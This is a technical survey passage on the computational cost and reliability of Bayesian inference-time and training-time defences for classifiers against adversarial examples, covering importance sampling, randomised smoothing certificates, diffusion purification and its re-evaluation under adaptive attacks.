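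The figure of 10¹⁷ candidates is already the more lenient of two requirements. The traditional rule sets the sample size by the variance of the weights, which gives about 10³² candidates for the same yes-or-no features. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed with a similar example that this rule can give a sample size far larger than accuracy requires. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance squares the weights, so rare and very large ones dominate it, whereas L averages their logarithms. That paper includes a case in which the mean squared error is infinite and L is finite. Even 10¹⁷ candidates don't guarantee a precise answer. The paper's error bound falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many candidates, although the true error may fall faster.

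A defender might not notice that the sample is too small, because the estimators for images rescale the weights to add up to 1, which hides that every candidate matched badly. For such estimates, Chatterjee and Diaconis constructed a yes-or-no question about x whose true probability can be close to 0. With e^(L−t) candidates, the estimated probability is exactly 1 with a chance of at least 1 − e^(−t/2). If the sample is 22,000 times too small (t = 10), the estimate is exactly 1 more than 99% of the time.

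Collapse might therefore explain some of the very confident errors that the MNIST estimators make in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. If a single stored digit receives all the weight, the system returns the network's prediction for that digit, which is usually confident. The system can still be accurate, since the stored digit that best explains x' often has the right label. But the paper does not report the weights, and collapse can't be the whole explanation. The online estimator can put all its weight on one stored digit under one posterior draw, while the offline estimator must spread its weight equally over the draws. Collapse alone should therefore make the online estimator more overconfident, yet it had the better negative log-likelihood.

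### Every candidate needs its own simulated attack

The figures so far are only numbers of candidates. To judge each candidate in ABC, the system must also solve the attacker's problem for it, so the total compute is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed for each attack.

If an attacker may flip up to four of the 76 malware features, there are about 1.4 million versions of each file to compare. For an image of 784 black-or-white pixels, the number is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. If each pixel has 256 levels of grey, a changed pixel can take any of 255 other values, and the number rises to about 7 × 10¹⁹.

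Each of these comparisons can take a lot of computation, because the attacker is uncertain about how the classifier will respond. In the malware experiment, Gallego and colleagues modelled the attacker's estimate for each altered file by averaging the classifier's probabilities over 40 nearby files. Even with only one change allowed, each simulated attack takes 77 × 40 = 3,080 classifier evaluations, unless the system reuses stored results. With up to four changes, it would take about 54 million. If the sampler keeps only one candidate in 3,000, collecting a hundred origins takes about 300,000 candidates, and each malicious candidate needs its own simulated attack.

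For images, however, enumeration is the easiest of these difficulties to avoid, because neural networks have gradients and a simulated attacker can use FGSM or PGD instead of trying every change. An attack with 50 steps takes about 50 gradient computations whether the image has 784 features or 150,528, although each computation takes longer on a larger image. The attacker may miss the best attack, but real attackers face the same limit. Enumeration remains a serious problem for yes-or-no features and for classifiers without gradients, such as decision trees. Gradients reduce the computation needed for each attack, but not the number of candidates.

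### Attacks that a computer can run but not score

The weighted estimators require the value of p(x'|x), which running an attack doesn't provide. The probability that PGD ends at a particular x' is the total probability of all the random starting points that lead there after, say, 50 steps, which has no simple formula. Without the random start, the attack has only one outcome, so the probability is zero for every other x', even one that differs imperceptibly from that outcome.

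The one-step attack has a usable formula only because the defender assumes, for the sake of the computation, that the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the result. A neural network could instead learn to produce the origin distribution directly by training on many simulated pairs of clean and attacked inputs. Arce and colleagues call this promising but did not test it.

On one A100, a powerful graphics processor, the Bayesian network took 1.6 milliseconds to classify an MNIST digit without protection and 2,470 milliseconds with the online weighted estimator, about 1,500 times as long. On a data set about wine quality, with 11 chemical measurements per wine, the time rose from 0.63 to 3.39 milliseconds, about five times as long. Both experiments used 100 stored inputs and five posterior draws, so the gap comes from the time needed to compute each weight, not the number of weights. Dimension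 is only part of the cause, because the digits also required a convolutional network, while the wines needed only a small, simpler one.

An accurate average would take longer than these times, because the number of stored inputs it needs grows with the dimension, and the number used here stayed at 100. If the time grows in proportion to the number of stored inputs, using all 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 25 minutes per query.

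The defender could save much of this time by simulating all the attacks in advance and only measuring distances when a query arrives. This is possible because the direction of the change in the one-step attack depends on the stored image and on θ, but not on x'. The system would then have to store an attacked copy of every image for each posterior draw, in addition to the clean images. That is easy for MNIST. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. At 224 by 224 pixels and one byte per feature, they take up about 193 gigabytes, and attacked copies for five posterior draws would add almost a terabyte. A large server can hold that much, so the memory is expensive but not prohibitive. However, even 1.28 million stored images are far fewer than 10¹⁷.

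### Do images have fewer dimensions than features?

The largest numbers above come from treating features as independent, which is false for images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and the corners of an MNIST image are almost always black. A candidate that matches one pixel is therefore likely to match many others.

The dimension d does not appear explicitly in some results on importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis report that Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos, Sanz-Alonso and Stuart proved that importance sampling is accurate once the sample is large compared with the average of p(x|x')/p(x) over the true origins. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses the same kind of measure and shows that the required sample can grow without limit as the dimension rises, as the observation becomes less noisy, or as the range of possibilities before the observation widens.

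Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, made the point precise for Gaussian models. They split the variation in the inputs into independent directions. For each direction j, they computed λ_j², the variance of the inputs in that direction divided by the variance of the observation noise. They called the sum of these ratios the effective dimension. If the sum stays bounded as d increases, the weights do not collapse. If λ_j² = 1/j, the sum grows only like the logarithm of d, from about 7 for 784 directions to 12.5 for 150,528.

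In such a model, the average of L over possible observations is half the sum of log(1 + λ_j²), so it grows with the effective dimension. The table gives the approximate number of candidates required, e^L, in three invented cases.

| Variance of the clean images | Noise in the attack model (standard deviation) | 784 features | 150,528 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | Equal to that of the images | 10¹¹⁸ | 10²²⁶⁵⁷ |
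| Falls as 1/j | Equal to that of the images in the first direction | 28 | 388 |
| Falls as 1/j | One tenth of that | 10⁶⁷ | 10¹⁸⁰ |

When observations are noisy, concentrating the variance in a few directions makes an impossible problem easy. This advantage disappears when the noise is small, because the ratio λ_j² is large even in directions where images vary little. Attacks on images are small by design. If an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 2 evenly over 784 pixels, each pixel changes by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a pen stroke can change a pixel from 0 to 1. The more precisely a defender can predict the attack, the less noise the attack model has, and the harder it is to find origins by proposing clean images at random.

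The defender could add noise to the attack model, but then the model would describe the attacker less accurately. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which reaches the difficult distribution through a series of intermediate ones so that no single step needs a huge sample. Bickel and colleagues doubted that this would work in very large systems because they conjectured that it would need too many intermediate steps. They also found that raising the weights to a fixed power between 0 and 1 does not prevent collapse. They did not study images, so their theorems don't show which row of the table is closest to a real attack on photographs.

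Choosing better candidates is a more promising approach. The number needed, e^L, depends on how they are chosen, and picking clean images at random makes no use of x'. Most plausible originals look very much like x', so a sampler that proposed images close to x' would need far fewer. But weighting those images correctly requires knowing how common each one is among clean images. A set of stored photographs can't provide this for a new image, so the defender needs a generative model that has learned the distribution p(x) and can produce new examples.

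### A good generative model may not be enough

Diffusion models, which are among the strongest image generators, turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Using them to produce clean images consistent with x' is harder than producing clean images alone, because they generate images without computing how probable those images are. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, notes that computing this probability is expensive, and that this and related costs make two standard families of samplers impractical: Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes a candidate in many random steps, and sequential Monte Carlo, which repeatedly reweights a population of candidates. The methods it reviews instead steer the denoising steps towards x'. The correct steering term usually involves another intractable integral, so these methods approximate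 it.

In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) studied how to draw images from the distribution that fits m measurements of an image, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the image's features plus a little Gaussian noise. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm can do this quickly in every case.

The proof uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplication is probably one, since a computer can quickly multiply two large primes but has no known fast way, on ordinary hardware, to recover them from the product. A collection of pictures could each have two large primes written in the top half and their product in the bottom half. Such a picture is easy to produce by picking the primes first and then multiplying them. But anyone who could always produce a plausible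 complete picture from the bottom half alone could factor large numbers.

In the simplest version of the construction, a neural network might be unable to represent the partly noisy pictures that a diffusion model passes through. Gupta and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that the problem is hard only because a network can't learn the distribution, so they hid the output of the one-way function in a fine pattern. Certain features may take only evenly spaced values, and each hidden bit shifts the whole grid of permitted values by half a step. Moderate noise blurs the grid, which makes the noisy distributions simple enough for a network of reasonable size. The diffusion model can then generate new examples quickly, but drawing examples that fit the measurements still requires inverting the function.

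If one-way functions exist, the time needed for posterior sampling grows faster than any fixed power of d. If some of them take exponential time to invert, it grows exponentially in m. This holds even if the sampler is allowed to be slightly inaccurate or fail occasionally. Plain rejection sampling, which generates images until one fits, also takes time roughly exponential in m, so no method can do much better in the worst case. Methods that evolve a population of candidates would also need exponentially many candidates.

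However, Gupta and colleagues proved their theorem for a distribution they designed to be difficult, and photographs do not contain encrypted messages about their own missing parts. They point out that people run approximate posterior samplers every day and that these seem to do a decent job. They conclude that a theory of when such samplers work will have to make assumptions about the data. The approximate methods in the 2025 survey are of this practical kind.

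The measurements in the theorem also differ from an attack. There are at most d/2 of them, so they leave much of the image undetermined, whereas an attacked image has a value for every pixel, usually close to the original. If x' were a clean image plus Gaussian noise of a known size, a well-trained diffusion model could start denoising from x' and sample from the correct distribution with the usual amount of computation. An attacker's changes are not Gaussian noise, because they depend on the image and the classifier, so this shortcut is not guaranteed to work for attacks. The hardness theorem does not cover attacks either.

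Finally, a classifier needs only the probability of each label, which is much less than a perfect sample of originals. A system that fills in the wrong numbers in the picture of the primes has failed as a sampler, but it will still classify the picture correctly if the label is "a page of digits".

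## Which inference-time approximations are affordable, and how well do they hold up?

A defender can reduce the computation needed to average over clean inputs by simplifying the origin distribution p(x|x') enough to sample from it directly. The simplified distribution may no longer reflect how attackers behave, so the defender has to test accuracy under attack separately from speed.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

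Randomised smoothing uses one of the simplest possible origin distributions. The system makes many copies of the received image x', adds fresh Gaussian noise to each one, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues prove that this is a special case of the Bayesian rule under three assumptions:

- The classifier uses a single best-fitting setting of θ instead of averaging over the posterior.
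- The prior p(x) is flat, so every possible array of pixel values is equally probable.
- The attack model is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature.

The proof is short. Bayes' rule multiplies the attack model by the prior, and a flat prior is a constant that drops out:

$$p(x \mid x') \propto p(x' \mid x)\, p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

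The distance from x to x' is the same as the distance from x' to x. Read as a function of x, the expression is therefore a Gaussian centred on x', and the Bayesian average becomes

$$p(y \mid x') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(x', \sigma^2 I)}\big[\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big]$$

The system only has to add noise to x' to draw a candidate. It doesn't need weights, simulated attacks or stored images, so the candidate counts that made exact sampling infeasible for images no longer apply.

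The formula averages probabilities, whereas smoothing usually counts labels. The two agree if the classifier samples each copy's label from p(y|x, θ), because the share of copies that receive a label then approaches that label's average probability.

These assumptions describe real attacks poorly. A flat prior makes television static as plausible as a photograph, and an attacker chooses changes that fool the classifier, not random ones. The noisy copies are also very different from clean photographs. With σ = 0.25 and 150,528 features, a typical copy lies at an L2 distance of 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97 from x'. A network trained only on clean photographs may label such images badly, so developers usually train it on images with the same kind of noise. This changes the training, but it requires no simulated attacks and adds little computation.

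### The certified radius

Despite these assumptions, smoothing comes with a guarantee against every attack below a certain size, whatever the attacker's motives or methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved it for L2 distance. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed label cannot change within a distance R of the image, where

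$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius comes from the worst case, the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues showed that this classifier's boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For a share p_A of the noisy copies to fall on the image's side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from the image. An attack of length r moves the centre of the noisy copies r closer to the boundary. Label A keeps its majority if the centre hasn't crossed it, that is, if r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A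 is at least as hard to fool, so the radius holds for it too.

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of the copies get the same label and 0.58 if 99% do. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these label probabilities alone, because for any attack beyond that radius, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

A defender can apply the guarantee to the image that arrives, x'. If the radius around x' exceeds the attacker's L2 budget, the clean image x lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the smoothed label. That label may still be wrong.

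### How many copies a certificate needs

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. Even in the best case, when all n copies receive the same label, the system can't conclude that p_A = 1. If it accepts a 0.1% risk of overstating the radius, the highest lower bound it can claim is 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius:

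| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius | Radius when σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies.

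Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the label and another 100,000 to bound its probability. On a graphics card of the time, each certificate took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. A newer card would be faster but would still have to run the classifier 100,000 times per certificate.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The system abstains if the leading label isn't clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, since an attack slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave two labels almost tied.

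A defender who needs to know how robust the system is in general can certify a set of test images once, then use the cheaper predictions in operation. The results on ImageNet show how much accuracy the guarantee costs:

| L2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
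| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph. It allows the attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or a single value by the full 255. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but destroys detail that the classifier needs.

### Small changes to every pixel

The L2 guarantee covers only small L-infinity budgets when an image has many features. If each of d features changes by ε, the L2 length of the attack is ε√d, so a certificate with radius R covers L-infinity budgets only up to R/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 features, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 0.0013 per feature, a third of one level in an 8-bit image. Covering four levels per feature, a common test budget for ImageNet, would require a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest in the table.

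Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that changing the kind of noise can help only a little with these budgets if the defender adds independent noise from the same distribution to every feature. They considered a classifier that uses only the sum of the features. An attacker who raises every feature by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise typically moves it by only σ√d, so the noise stops hiding the attack once ε is larger than roughly σ/√d. Changing the shape of the noise distribution makes little difference because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of each term's distribution.

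Suppose that, for the photograph above, σ = 0.25 and the leading label has a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%. Gaussian noise then certifies about 0.4 levels per feature, and the bound limits any other noise of this kind to about 1.2.

Uniform noise does even worse, although it fills a cube, the same shape as an L-infinity budget. If the attacker shifts the cube by 1% of its width in each of 3,072 dimensions, the old and new cubes share only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of their volume. A classifier could therefore treat almost every noisy copy differently after the attack.

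In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the independence assumption. They proved that if a noise distribution guarantees robustness to a fixed L-infinity budget for all classifiers, its variance must grow at least in proportion to d in 99% of the features. Gaussian smoothing, with the L2 radius divided by √d, is therefore close to the best possible.

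These results limit what a defender can prove without examining the classifier, so a particular network may be more robust than its certificate shows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for any certificate that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. It mentions a method that obtains larger radii by extracting more information from the classifier but is 100 times slower. A certificate that takes 110 seconds would then take about three hours.

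Higher resolution alone doesn't make the problem worse, however. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture tolerates more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 identical pixels, a classifier can average each block and reduce the noise by a factor of four. The defender can then use four times as much noise and certify four times the L2 radius. Since √d is also four times as large, the L-infinity radius stays the same. But that radius was already small. Even for a CIFAR-10 photograph, covering the usual test budget of eight levels per feature requires an L2 radius of 1.74.

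### Restoring a single clean image

Unlike smoothing, adversarial purification uses information about what clean images look like, but it usually doesn't average over the possible originals. A generative model turns x' into one plausible clean image x̂, and the classifier labels x̂ as if it were the original. Arce and colleagues describe most purifiers as replacing the whole origin distribution with a single point.

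Restoring only the most likely original can lead to a different decision than averaging over all the possible originals. Suppose x' has three possible originals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the classifier gives the label "2" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on them. The weighted average is 0.42, so if there are only two labels, the defender should choose the other one. Restoring only the most likely original gives 0.9, so the system confidently answers "2". The shortcut does no harm if all the plausible originals have the same label.

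Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which purifies an image in three steps:

1. Mix the received image with Gaussian noise z to get √α x' + √(1 − α) z. If α = 0.9, for example, the system scales the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.
2. Run a diffusion model's denoising process from that level of noise back to a clean image x̂.
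3. Give x̂ to an ordinary classifier.

A diffusion model can correctly sample possible originals of an image corrupted by Gaussian noise, but not necessarily of one altered by an attack. DiffPure therefore adds enough Gaussian noise to make the attack a minor part of the total change. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images never become more different as the noise increases. With enough noise they are nearly the same, so the denoiser can treat a noisy attacked image as a noisy clean one.

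Too much noise also removes whatever identifies the object. Nie and colleagues bounded the distance between the restored image and the clean one by the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is lowest with no noise at all, when the system returns its input, x', so it explains why too much noise is harmful but doesn't prove that a moderate amount removes an attack.

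The best amount of noise in DiffPure also depends on the attack, so a defender who expects the wrong attack will choose the wrong amount. On CIFAR-10, the best value of t*, the fraction of the full noising process that the system uses, was 0.075 for an L-infinity attack, 0.1 for an L2 attack and 0.15 for an attack that slightly bends the image. Nie and colleagues present DiffPure as a defence that assumes nothing about the attack. That is true of the diffusion model, which is trained without attacked images, but not of the choice of t*.

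The number of network evaluations also depends on t*. Diffusion models commonly divide the full process into 1,000 steps, each of which runs the denoising network once. The main L-infinity tests used a t* of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, or about 100 and 150 steps, and the classifier adds one more evaluation. Smoothing with 100 copies takes a similar number of evaluations, but the copies can run in parallel, whereas each denoising step needs the result of the previous one. More processors therefore can't shorten the wait for one image by much. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks.

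Both the added noise and the denoising are random, so repeated runs on the same x' can give different images. A defender could approximate the Bayesian average by classifying several of them. Twenty restored images would take about 2,000 network evaluations for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet.

### The re-evaluation of diffusion purification

At first, DiffPure seemed to outperform training-time protection. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, which could change each feature by up to eight levels. The best comparable network adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.2% under attack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to four levels per feature, DiffPure reached 40.9% under attack with one common architecture and 43.2% with another, compared with 37.9% and 35.5% for the best adversarially trained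 networks.

These figures depend on how well the attack handles the defence. To attack the whole system, an attacker must work out how a change in x' affects the result after dozens of random denoising steps. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and a weak attack makes the defence look strong. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how researchers had tested these defences and proposed new guidelines. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a later purifier, tested DiffPure with an attack that followed the entire process and accounted for its randomness much more thoroughly.

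| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Attack designed for earlier purifiers (Nie and colleagues) | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | 70.6% |
| Stronger adaptive attack (*ADBM*) | 45.8% |

The setups may differ in details other than the attack, but a fall of 25 points is too large to be chance, since Nie and colleagues used 512 test images, for which the typical sampling error is about two points. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that later testing found the original improvement was overestimated. DiffPure, at about 46%, is well below adversarial training, which it had appeared to beat, at 65%.

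Randomness probably accounts for much of the error. In the original tests, accuracy under attack was 70.6% with a random denoising process and only 39.9% with a deterministic one. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence stronger. However, randomness can also hide the direction in which an attacker should change the image without making the classifier any less vulnerable. The results in *ADBM* favour this explanation, because under the stronger attack the two kinds of denoising are less than five points apart:

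| Denoising process | Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (DDPM) | 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| Random (DDPM) | 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 100 | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 10 | 92.2% | 41.0% |

In the same table, reducing deterministic denoising from 100 steps to 10 lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under attack by only 0.2. A defender can therefore save about 90% of the computation while losing little accuracy. With the random process, the same reduction lowers both measures by about five points.

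DiffPure was also meant to protect against unforeseen attacks. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a network trained against L-infinity attacks was 19.2% accurate under a larger L2 attack and 4.8% accurate when the attacker bent the image. DiffPure scored 70.9% and 55.0%. Those scores come from the same generation of tests as the inflated 70.6%, so DiffPure's true accuracy is probably lower. The gaps are wide enough that some of the advantage may remain, but only tests with stronger attacks of each kind could confirm it.

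### Asking how well each label explains the image

A diffusion model can also classify images itself. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* mentions diffusion models among generative classifiers, which score each label by p(x'|y)p(y). To avoid computing exact probabilities, a practical system can add noise to the image, use the model to remove it on the assumption that the label is "cat", then "dog" and so on, and choose the label with the smallest error. It has to repeat this at many noise levels to get a stable answer. With 100 noisy copies per label, it would run the network 1,000 times for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 100,000 times for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is as many runs as a smoothing certificate needs. Unless the defender adds an attack model, such a classifier also treats x' as a clean image, so any robustness has to come from the generative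 model being harder to fool.

### Averaging over small shifts

If an attack depends on the exact position of each pixel, moving the image slightly may weaken it. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that makes copies of the received image, each shifted by up to s pixels horizontally and vertically. The network computes a map of internal features for each copy. The system then realigns the maps with the original, averages them and classifies the result. This defense needs no training or generative model.

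There are (2s + 1)² possible shifts, including no shift. The network therefore processes 9 copies if s = 1, 25 if s = 2 and 49 if s = 3. The copies can run in parallel, and even 49 is about half the number that Cohen and colleagues used for their quick predictions.

Lao and colleagues describe the method as marginalising over shifts with a uniform prior, but it averages over shifted copies of the attacked image, not over the clean images it may have come from. Averaging helps if the attack distorts the copies in unrelated ways. N copies then reduce the typical distortion to 1/√N of its original size, so 49 copies reduce it to one seventh. An attacker who knows about the shifts can look for a change that distorts all the copies in the same way.

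Lao and colleagues attacked a small vision transformer, a common type of image network, that was 72.9% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. When the attack could change each feature by up to four levels, accuracy was 27.9% with 9 copies, 36.4% with 25 and 42.5% with 49. They report that using 49 copies recovered 55.8% of the accuracy lost to the attack, which implies that the undefended network was only about 4% accurate under attack. With changes of up to eight levels, accuracy with 49 copies was 25.8%.

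The CIFAR-10 results include an attacker who takes the shifts into account, unlike the main ImageNet results. Lao and colleagues added the method to an adversarially trained network and attacked it using PGD with 100 steps. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.2% if the attacker ignored the shifts, but only to 52.4% if the attacker knew every one of them, which removed about a third of the improvement. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 84.9% compared with 85.0%. The informed attack took eight times as long to produce, which would deter some attackers but not those with enough computing power. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 49.8%, but Lao and colleagues give no such result for the informed attacker. Given what happened to DiffPure, 52.4% is the safer figure for judging the method.

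### Training a sampler in advance

Diffusion purification is slow because it restores each image gradually, from scratch. A developer could use distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the output of the full denoising process in a single pass. This would cut each query from about 100 denoising steps to one, plus the classifier. Nie and colleagues suggested using faster diffusion models. The small loss from cutting 100 deterministic steps to 10 in *ADBM* is encouraging, but a single pass might not be as good.

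A one-pass purifier would also be easier to test. The most direct way to trace the effect of a change through the whole process uses memory that grows with the number of steps, which encouraged the weak tests of DiffPure. A single step would make a thorough attack practical for researchers, but also for real attackers.

Distillation copies a purifier that has never seen an attack. Neural posterior estimation, which Arce and colleagues suggest but did not test, would learn the origin distribution from simulated attacks instead. The developer takes many clean images, attacks each one and trains a network q to assign high probability to the original image when it sees the attacked one:

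$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x),\; x' \sim p(x' \mid x)}\big[\log q(x \mid x')\big]$$

For any given x', this average is highest when q(x|x') equals the true origin distribution p(x|x'), so a flexible enough network with enough simulated pairs would learn it. The method works even with PGD, because the developer only has to run the attack.

Training a sampler in advance moves computation from the query to training. Simulating a million pairs with a 50-step attack takes about 50 million gradient computations, before the sampler itself is trained. If the sampler then produces an image in one pass, a query with 20 draws takes 20 passes through the sampler and 20 through the classifier. At about 1.5 milliseconds per pass, the speed of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet predictions, these 40 passes would take 60 milliseconds even without parallel processing. A sampler is likely to be slower than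 a classifier, so the real figure would be higher, but still far below the 2,470 milliseconds that the online weighted estimator took for an MNIST digit.

The network has to represent a complicated distribution over whole images, and if it learns that distribution badly, an average over its samples will be biased. Sequential versions of the method choose new simulations to suit one particular observation, so they would have to repeat much of the work for every x'. A classifier with many queries therefore needs a version that trains once for all inputs.

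The simulated attacks target the original classifier, but a fully informed attacker will target the classifier and the sampler together. This changes the distribution of attacked images, and the sampler is no longer correct for the new distribution. The developer can simulate attacks on the combined system and retrain the sampler, but each round of retraining changes the system that the next attack targets.

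A defender who needs only the label can skip restoring the image. The same simulated attacks provide pairs of an attacked image x' and its label y, which can be used to train a network to predict y directly from x'. Each query then takes a single pass through the network, with no sampling. Because the attacker now targets this network, the simulated attacks have to target it during training.

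## How does moving protection into training avoid the hard step?

Training on simulated attacks starts with a clean image x and its label y from the training set. The program attacks x to produce x', so the original image is already known. At inference time, the system receives only x' and must sample its possible originals from p(x|x'). Sampling x' from p(x'|x) during training requires only a model of the attacker and, for images, the classifier's gradient.

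In the doctoral thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) counts the possible originals for a spam filter that records whether each of 54 words is present. If the attacker may change any number of words, a received email has 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, possible originals. Forward simulation doesn't need to list these originals, although it must still solve the attacker's problem once for each training email. Each attack simulated in training also becomes a usable example, whereas the ABC sampler discards every simulation that fails to match x'.

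### The average that training computes

Suppose the developer trains a network on simulated pairs of an attacked input x' and its label y, with the usual loss −log p(y|x', θ). For any given x', the average loss is lowest when the network's probability for each label equals that label's share of the pairs with that x'. Those shares are p(y|x'), the same probabilities that take so much computation to find in inference-time protection.

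In the earlier spam example, training on simulated attacks gives the same probability as averaging over origins. Out of ten million emails, 1,000 are the friendly message x', of which 20% are spam, and 2,000 are the advertisement, of which 90% are spam. The simulated attacker turns half of the advertisements into copies of x'. The training set then holds 2,000 copies of x', of which 200 + 900 = 1,100 are spam, so a filter that fits these data gives x' a 0.55 probability of being spam.

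If the simulated attacker alters only spam, all 1,000 altered advertisements are spam and the filter learns the correct answer, 0.60, which the inference-time rule misses. Training on simulated pairs gets this right because the simulation can use the label to select what to attack.

For photographs, no x' occurs twice, so the network must generalise from similar images instead of counting labels. Training replaces the infeasible computation with a learning problem, which a network will solve badly if it is too small or has too few examples. The program must also generate new attacks as θ changes, so that they target the current network.

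### Scores that double as densities

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* puts this idea into practice and adds a condition on how probable the attacked inputs look to the model. A neural network gives each label k a score f_θ(x)[k], and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \frac{\exp f_\theta(x)[y]}{\sum_k \exp f_\theta(x)[k]}$$

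The same scores can define a density over the inputs themselves. An energy-based model treats exp f_θ(x)[y] as an unnormalised joint density of the image and its label. Summing over labels then gives

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \frac{\sum_k \exp f_\theta(x)[k]}{Z(\theta)}$$

The normalising constant Z(θ) makes the density integrate to 1. Computing it would require an integral over all possible images. However, it has the same value for every image, so it cancels when the developer compares a clean image with an attacked one:

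$$\log p(x' \mid \theta) - \log p(x \mid \theta) = \log \sum_k \exp f_\theta(x')[k] - \log \sum_k \exp f_\theta(x)[k]$$

Computing the right-hand side takes two runs of the network. The negative of each log-sum is the energy of the image, so an image with low energy has a high density under the model.

The training objective has four terms, which bring together the fit to the labels, the comparison of densities and the prior on θ. A simple objective of this kind, summed over the training examples, is

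$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \Big[ \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + \log p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta) - \big|\log p(x_i' \mid \theta) - \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\big| \Big] + \log p(\theta)$$

A network scores well on it by labelling both versions of each image correctly and giving them similar densities.

### Drawing attacks and parameters with noise

To draw x' from p(x'|x), the program runs a gradient attack with random elements. In the version that Gallego Alcalá sets out, each step is

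$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t, \theta) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi_t$$

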